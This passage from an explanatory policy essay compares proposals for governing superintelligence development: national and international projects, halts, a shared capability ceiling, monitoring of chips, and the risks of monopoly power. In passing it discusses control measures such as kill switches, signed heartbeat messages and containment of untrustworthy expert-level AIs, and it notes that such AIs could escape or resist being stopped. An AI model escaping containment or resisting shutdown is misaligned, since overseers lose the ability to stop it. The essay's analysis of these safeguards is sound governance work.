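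If these trends continued, anyone could download a model as good as the project's current best within about a year. AISI treats this delay as time for defenders to prepare, and a project could use it in the same way against misuse. But the delay would be shorter than Amodei's extra year or two, so if the project paused for that long to address misalignment, open developers could reach the same dangerous point before the pause ended.

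A merger might lengthen the lag by cutting off distillation and ending American open releases. Interconnects also expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to run short of money, which would slow their progress some months later. If AI sped up the leader's research to four times today's pace, a four-month lag would equal sixteen months of progress at today's pace, provided that the followers' own AIs had not yet sped up their research too.

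The United States could ban its own developers from publishing weights, but it could not recall the copies already on people's computers or stop a Chinese company from publishing more. To keep its monopoly for years, an American project would need China to give up its strategy of encouraging open releases.

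## One shared world project, or many developers under common limits

China might agree to stop encouraging open releases in return for something like a share in the project that would benefit from this. This is one reason some people prefer an international project to an American one. Most of their proposals combine a shared project with a ban on frontier development outside it, and most of the reduction in extinction risk may come from the ban.

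### Separating the project from the ban

Governments could adopt either measure without the other. The table shows the four combinations, with an invented figure for the risk of extinction under each.

| | No ban on outside projects | Ban on outside projects |
|---|---|---|
| No shared project | Companies and countries compete, as in late 2026: 20% | Nobody may build superintelligence: 2% |
| Shared project | The project competes with everyone else: 28% | The project has a monopoly: 7% |

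In this example, outside developers have a 20% chance of causing extinction if nobody stops them, and a ban removes nine tenths of that risk. The shared project has a 10% chance of causing extinction if competition from rivals makes it hurry, and a 5% chance otherwise.

Moving from open competition to a monopoly cuts the risk from 20% to 7%, and the ban accounts for all of that reduction. The ban alone would cut the risk to 2%, but the shared project adds five points because it is still trying to build a superintelligence. Without a ban, the project is one more competitor. Even if it absorbed enough companies to halve the risk from developers outside it, the total would be 19%, one point lower than with no project.

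Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, similarly argues that a shared project of the kind actually proposed would not close competing companies or stop a powerful country from starting its own programme. It might use much of the world's talent and computing power, but he doubts that any version now feasible would be big enough to get far ahead. He gives the example of Intelsat, a treaty organisation based in Washington that built a global satellite network. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded with a rival network, Intersputnik.

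A project could still be worth its extra risk if it made governments more likely to agree to the ban. Suppose they have a 20% chance of agreeing to a ban that lets nobody build superintelligence, and a 60% chance of agreeing to one that gives them all a share in a joint project. If they fail to agree, competition continues. The average risk is then about 16% if they seek only a ban, and 12% if they offer the project as well. Bostrom thinks China might be more willing to close its own programmes for an intergovernmental project than for an American company. A project could also help if the ban was likely to collapse one day, because the project might have built an aligned superintelligence by then that could protect people afterwards.

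### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill worked out a project of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He chose Intelsat as his model because its member countries owned shares and voted roughly in proportion to their investment. He tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, and expects many of his details to be wrong.

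The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments could buy shares and join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence.

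The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

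The vote shares might restrain the United States less than they seem to, because companies could own shares but couldn't vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and their shares didn't count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. The requirement that six founders agree would then be the only real check, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out.

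Major decisions include which goals to give the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. They don't include starting the next training run, although that may matter more for misalignment than any of these. A general policy on how to scale up safely would need two thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could apparently order the next run by itself.

MacAskill adds technical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has built AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. In a version Bostrom describes, several countries would regularly send signed messages to a data centre, which would keep running only while enough of them arrived. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its model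 weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The switches could also help against misalignment, because a worried government in Tokyo or Berlin might be able to join others in stopping a dangerous system, if the system was still too weak to prevent it.

### How the project would gain time

Members would stop competing and would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise carry out, to get decisively ahead. If algorithms improve about sixfold a year, a rival would need roughly seven months of progress to make up for a threefold difference in computing power, and fifteen months for a tenfold one. MacAskill thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He accepts that larger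 runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks having more control over the last stages justifies this.

The ban in his draft treaty would not cover all frontier models. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and would have to let inspectors confirm that the resulting model could not automate much AI research. But some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶. Under the draft's initial limit, a company could keep training such models outside the project, and could even use ten times as much computation. The project could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but it would have to keep doing so, against the wishes of companies that wanted to train just below it.

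If China stayed out but stopped frontier training, it would be in good standing and would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Such countries would split a reserved 10% of the project, half of it equally and half by population, so China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get a little under 1%. If it kept training frontier models, members would cut off all AI-related trade with it.

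A government that expected superintelligence to determine who held world power might find 1% unattractive, and a trade ban might convince it that it needed its own AI. The project would then face much the same foreign rival as a purely American project would. The shared project might have a longer lead, because its members make most of the equipment for advanced chips, but MacAskill warns that it might also be more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure. He admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, but still prefers his plan to a project run by the United Nations, which he thinks is less feasible and more likely to reach a stalemate.

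### What "CERN for AI" means

Many people call an international project a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where many countries share the cost of particle accelerators. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the name for a civilian project that a small group of companies and countries would start and others would join. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, divides the work into four steps:

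1. The members build chips and data centres that even the most capable states could not break into.
2. They pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on a plan for going further.
3. They combine their computing power and methods to build AI far beyond human level.
4. They share the benefits, mostly by giving the world access to weaker versions of the system.

MacAskill would start the larger training runs fairly soon, whereas Brundage wants security and safety well advanced before the members pool what they know about making AI more capable. Brundage's order makes an early failure less damaging, because if the members couldn't agree on a safety plan, they would still have better security and more safety research, and they would not yet have combined their strongest systems. But he would not freeze capabilities during the first two steps, so members could go on competing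 until the merger. He also expects progress to speed up once they pool their resources, and calls that the most dangerous step if done carelessly.

Brundage, like MacAskill, relies on a large lead. He suggests that a small project would then have no chance of catching up, even if it ignored safety completely. That is true of a small project, but not of one funded by China's government.

Other people use the name "CERN for AI" for very different institutions. According to a comment on *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used it, for purposes ranging from testing models to securing computing power for Europe. Chatham House uses it for a global institution for safety research. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* describes a European effort to build AI that people can trust, and CFG's *CERN for AI* would let like-minded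 countries outside the EU take part.

A safety laboratory could make safer AI possible for every developer without building anything dangerous itself, but its discoveries would help only if developers used them. A European project to build advanced models would add another competitor, perhaps a more careful one. Neither would create a monopoly, so arguments for a single builder don't support either.

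### A halt before any project

Researchers at MIRI propose a ban and no joint project, at least at first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want countries to stop dangerous advances in AI but keep the safe applications they already have. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse. A cautious joint project might be possible then, but it would start after alignment was solved and so would not be the way to solve it.

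Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a joint project could work only under a ban, since its researchers would otherwise not have enough time. They still oppose one now because nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely, and they expect its leaders to eventually approve an experiment that is too dangerous. They want people to build smarter-than-human AI eventually. In the meantime, If Anyone Builds It recommends investing in making adult humans more intelligent, so that better researchers can work on the problem. That could take decades, and the halt would have to last as long.

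The length of the halt is its main weakness. A comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), apparently by one of the people behind *AI 2040*, put the chance of the scenario's deal collapsing or badly weakening before 2040 at about 50%. The deal begins in 2029, so that estimate covers 11 years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have only about a 15% chance of surviving 30 years. Political habits might make an old agreement more stable, but cheaper chips and better algorithms would make it harder to enforce.

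A failed halt could also leave the world worse off. If factories kept making chips during the halt, developers would have far more computing power when it ended and might reach superintelligence much faster. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* therefore suggests that governments reduce the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones. That would give the world longer to negotiate a new agreement, but at a much higher economic cost.

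### Many developers under a shared ceiling

*AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. Each country would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing. The plan calls for neither a single project nor a complete halt. *AI 2040* co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look* (2026)).

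In the scenario, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They locate nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies publish everything about how they train their models, but conversations with customers stay private. Both governments set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the governments pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence in 2040 only because by then they are very confident it will be aligned. If they weren't confident, they could extend the pause.

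Plan A is designed to work even if the expert-level AIs are untrustworthy. They run in guarded data centres with such slow outside connections that copying their weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and people investigate anything suspicious. These precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan requires developers to stop well before they build one.

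Dozens of companies could reach the ceiling without racing like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because none could win by going past it. Publication would also let each company's critics look for mistakes. However, each company would run enormous numbers of expert-level AIs for years, and a single careless company might let some escape.

Publication also carries a risk. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worries that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open models dangerously capable. If that happened, governments could stop further publication, but people would still know the techniques already published. Another critic, replying to Mowshowitz, doubts that the world could hold millions of expert-level AIs at the ceiling for years without losing control. The reply was that the agreement would regulate all research on lawful chips, and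 a secret project would have far too few chips to move quickly.

The choice between a halt and Plan A depends largely on whether AIs at about the level of human experts would help solve alignment before they became too dangerous to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade, but he thinks it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do so in a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that he has assumed the hardest part, which is getting the AIs aligned. A halt also has simpler rules. It is easier for an inspector to check whether a company has trained a new model than to judge whether its argument for training one is sound.

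Even Plan A's supporters expect it to be dangerous. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compared it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", because he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if countries adopt it. The project puts the chance that they will adopt it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo still believes that every alternative is worse. Since the launch of AI 2040, Larsen has pointed out that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth, so Plan A may compare differently with the alternatives when somebody does.

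*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much time they gain for safety work. Strong international cooperation gains about ten years, a lead secured by the US government one to three years, and a leading company's own lead two to nine months. By this measure, a rising ceiling that includes China might gain more time than a single project that excludes it. The figures are assumptions about what each level of political support would make possible, and gaining ten years requires by far the most support.

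China might not agree to Plan A either. Astral Codex Ten argues that the deal would appeal to China because China is behind and the deal would in effect enforce a tie. One critic whom Mowshowitz cites thinks China would accept equality but not a deal that made American superiority permanent, while another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If they are right, China would be even less likely to accept an organisation in which the United States held 52% of the vote than to accept Plan A.

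### Keeping development in companies

Bostrom proposes an "open global investment" model, in which companies would develop AGI and private investors, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to confiscate the companies. The government would still set safety rules and could halt a company's development until it met them.

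Bostrom argues that a foreign government with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. This arrangement could also start at once, since it relies on ordinary company law instead of a new treaty organisation. But he says shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects. Shared ownership would mainly lower enmity a little, not reduce the number of developers.

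He doesn't take a position on whether there should be one company or several. If a government wanted only one, it could license a single company and press other countries to ban the rest. The ban would serve the same purpose as in MacAskill's plan, but the licensed company would own the project.

Wide ownership could make development harder to stop. If millions of people's pensions depended on the company, a two-year pause might cost them a lot, and they would complain to politicians. The shareholders' own lives would also be at stake, and Bostrom expects a widely owned company to give more weight to interests besides profit. But shareholders would first have to believe the warning that the AI was dangerous, and the managers explaining it would also own shares, which could give them a financial reason to play down the danger.

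### Finding hidden projects

All of these plans except open global investment in its basic form depend on stopping or slowing work outside the agreed limits, but what inspectors need to find varies from plan to plan.

| Plan | What inspectors would have to find |
|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Unapproved training runs above the limit |
| MIRI's halt | Any work that makes AI dangerously more capable |
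| Plan A | Chips outside declared data centres, and work above the ceiling inside them |
| One licensed company | Unlicensed projects at home and abroad |

Inspectors would probably start with chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips, few factories can make them, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors at the factories could follow new chips to licensed buyers, and sales records would help them find most existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

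Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. The same data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and its owner will not want foreign inspectors to read the customers' data or copy the model. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) reports that the tools for telling these uses apart are not ready. He isn't an expert, but his conclusion fits Astral Codex Ten's estimate that the technology would take one or two years to prepare. David writes that if governments agreed on a pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them turn the data centres back on, so an agreement would cost much less.

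A secret project could still use the chips that inspectors missed. The comment that gave the deal even odds also estimated that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and around a 10% chance of secretly building AI at the level of top human experts before 2040.

That low figure depends on algorithms improving slowly. If they kept improving about sixfold a year, the secret project could make up a thirtyfold disadvantage in about two years and train a model as good as the best from before the deal. That model would still be well short of superintelligence, and research should slow once governments restrict it. But Plan A would publish new methods, which the secret project could use. A halt would produce fewer new methods to copy, although it would leave the world without expert-level AIs to help with defence if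 the secret project succeeded.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws lessons for AI from the history of nuclear verification. He advises negotiators not to plan for the worst case, and to prepare the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely. The advice about worst cases may be harder to follow for superintelligence. A country that cheats by hiding a few warheads gains little against a rival with thousands, but one hidden superintelligence might kill everyone. Inspectors would therefore need to find a secret project long before it succeeded, and governments would need to agree beforehand on how to respond.

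Inspectors also need governments that will act on what they report. In Plan A, each country would know that if the agreement broke down, others could destroy the data centres it had built since the deal. Kokotajlo supports this threat because computing power might have grown ten- or a hundredfold by then, so a new race would otherwise go much faster than the old one. MacAskill relies more on trade, and the treaty would bar countries that broke the rules from buying chips or AI products. Trade sanctions are less likely to start a war, but a country that already had enough chips might simply accept them.

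### The danger of a monopoly on power

A single project with a worldwide ban could give a very small group more power than any government has had. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies align their AIs, one person or a small group might control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. This risk differs from misalignment, and better alignment would make it worse because the AIs would do what the people controlling them wanted.

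A monopoly on developing superintelligence could lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of a permanent world dictatorship. Suppose it cut the first risk by five percentage points and raised the second by fifteen. Two people who agreed on those figures could still disagree about the project, because someone who thought such a dictatorship half as bad as extinction would reject the monopoly, while someone who thought it a tenth as bad would accept it.

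Secrecy would add to the danger. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, as vice-president, did not learn of it until Roosevelt died. AGI could increase the danger further by taking over work in intelligence, policing and the armed forces that now requires the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might refuse.

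MacAskill hopes that a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country, because each member would fear the others and insist on safeguards. His draft treaty would forbid any AI loyal to a single country or person. Brundage wants to keep the technology in one project but spread out the power to decide how to use it. Some decisions might go to people chosen by lottery, so that a country with a secret project could not use its vote to delay everyone else. Kokotajlo thinks any monopoly is a mistake, and would let other companies and countries catch up.

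Sharing power can also affect the risk of misalignment, depending on which decisions need wide agreement. If six of a project's nine governments must approve its next training run, four doubtful governments can stop it. But if six must agree to order a halt, four that want to continue can keep the project running even when the other five want to stop.
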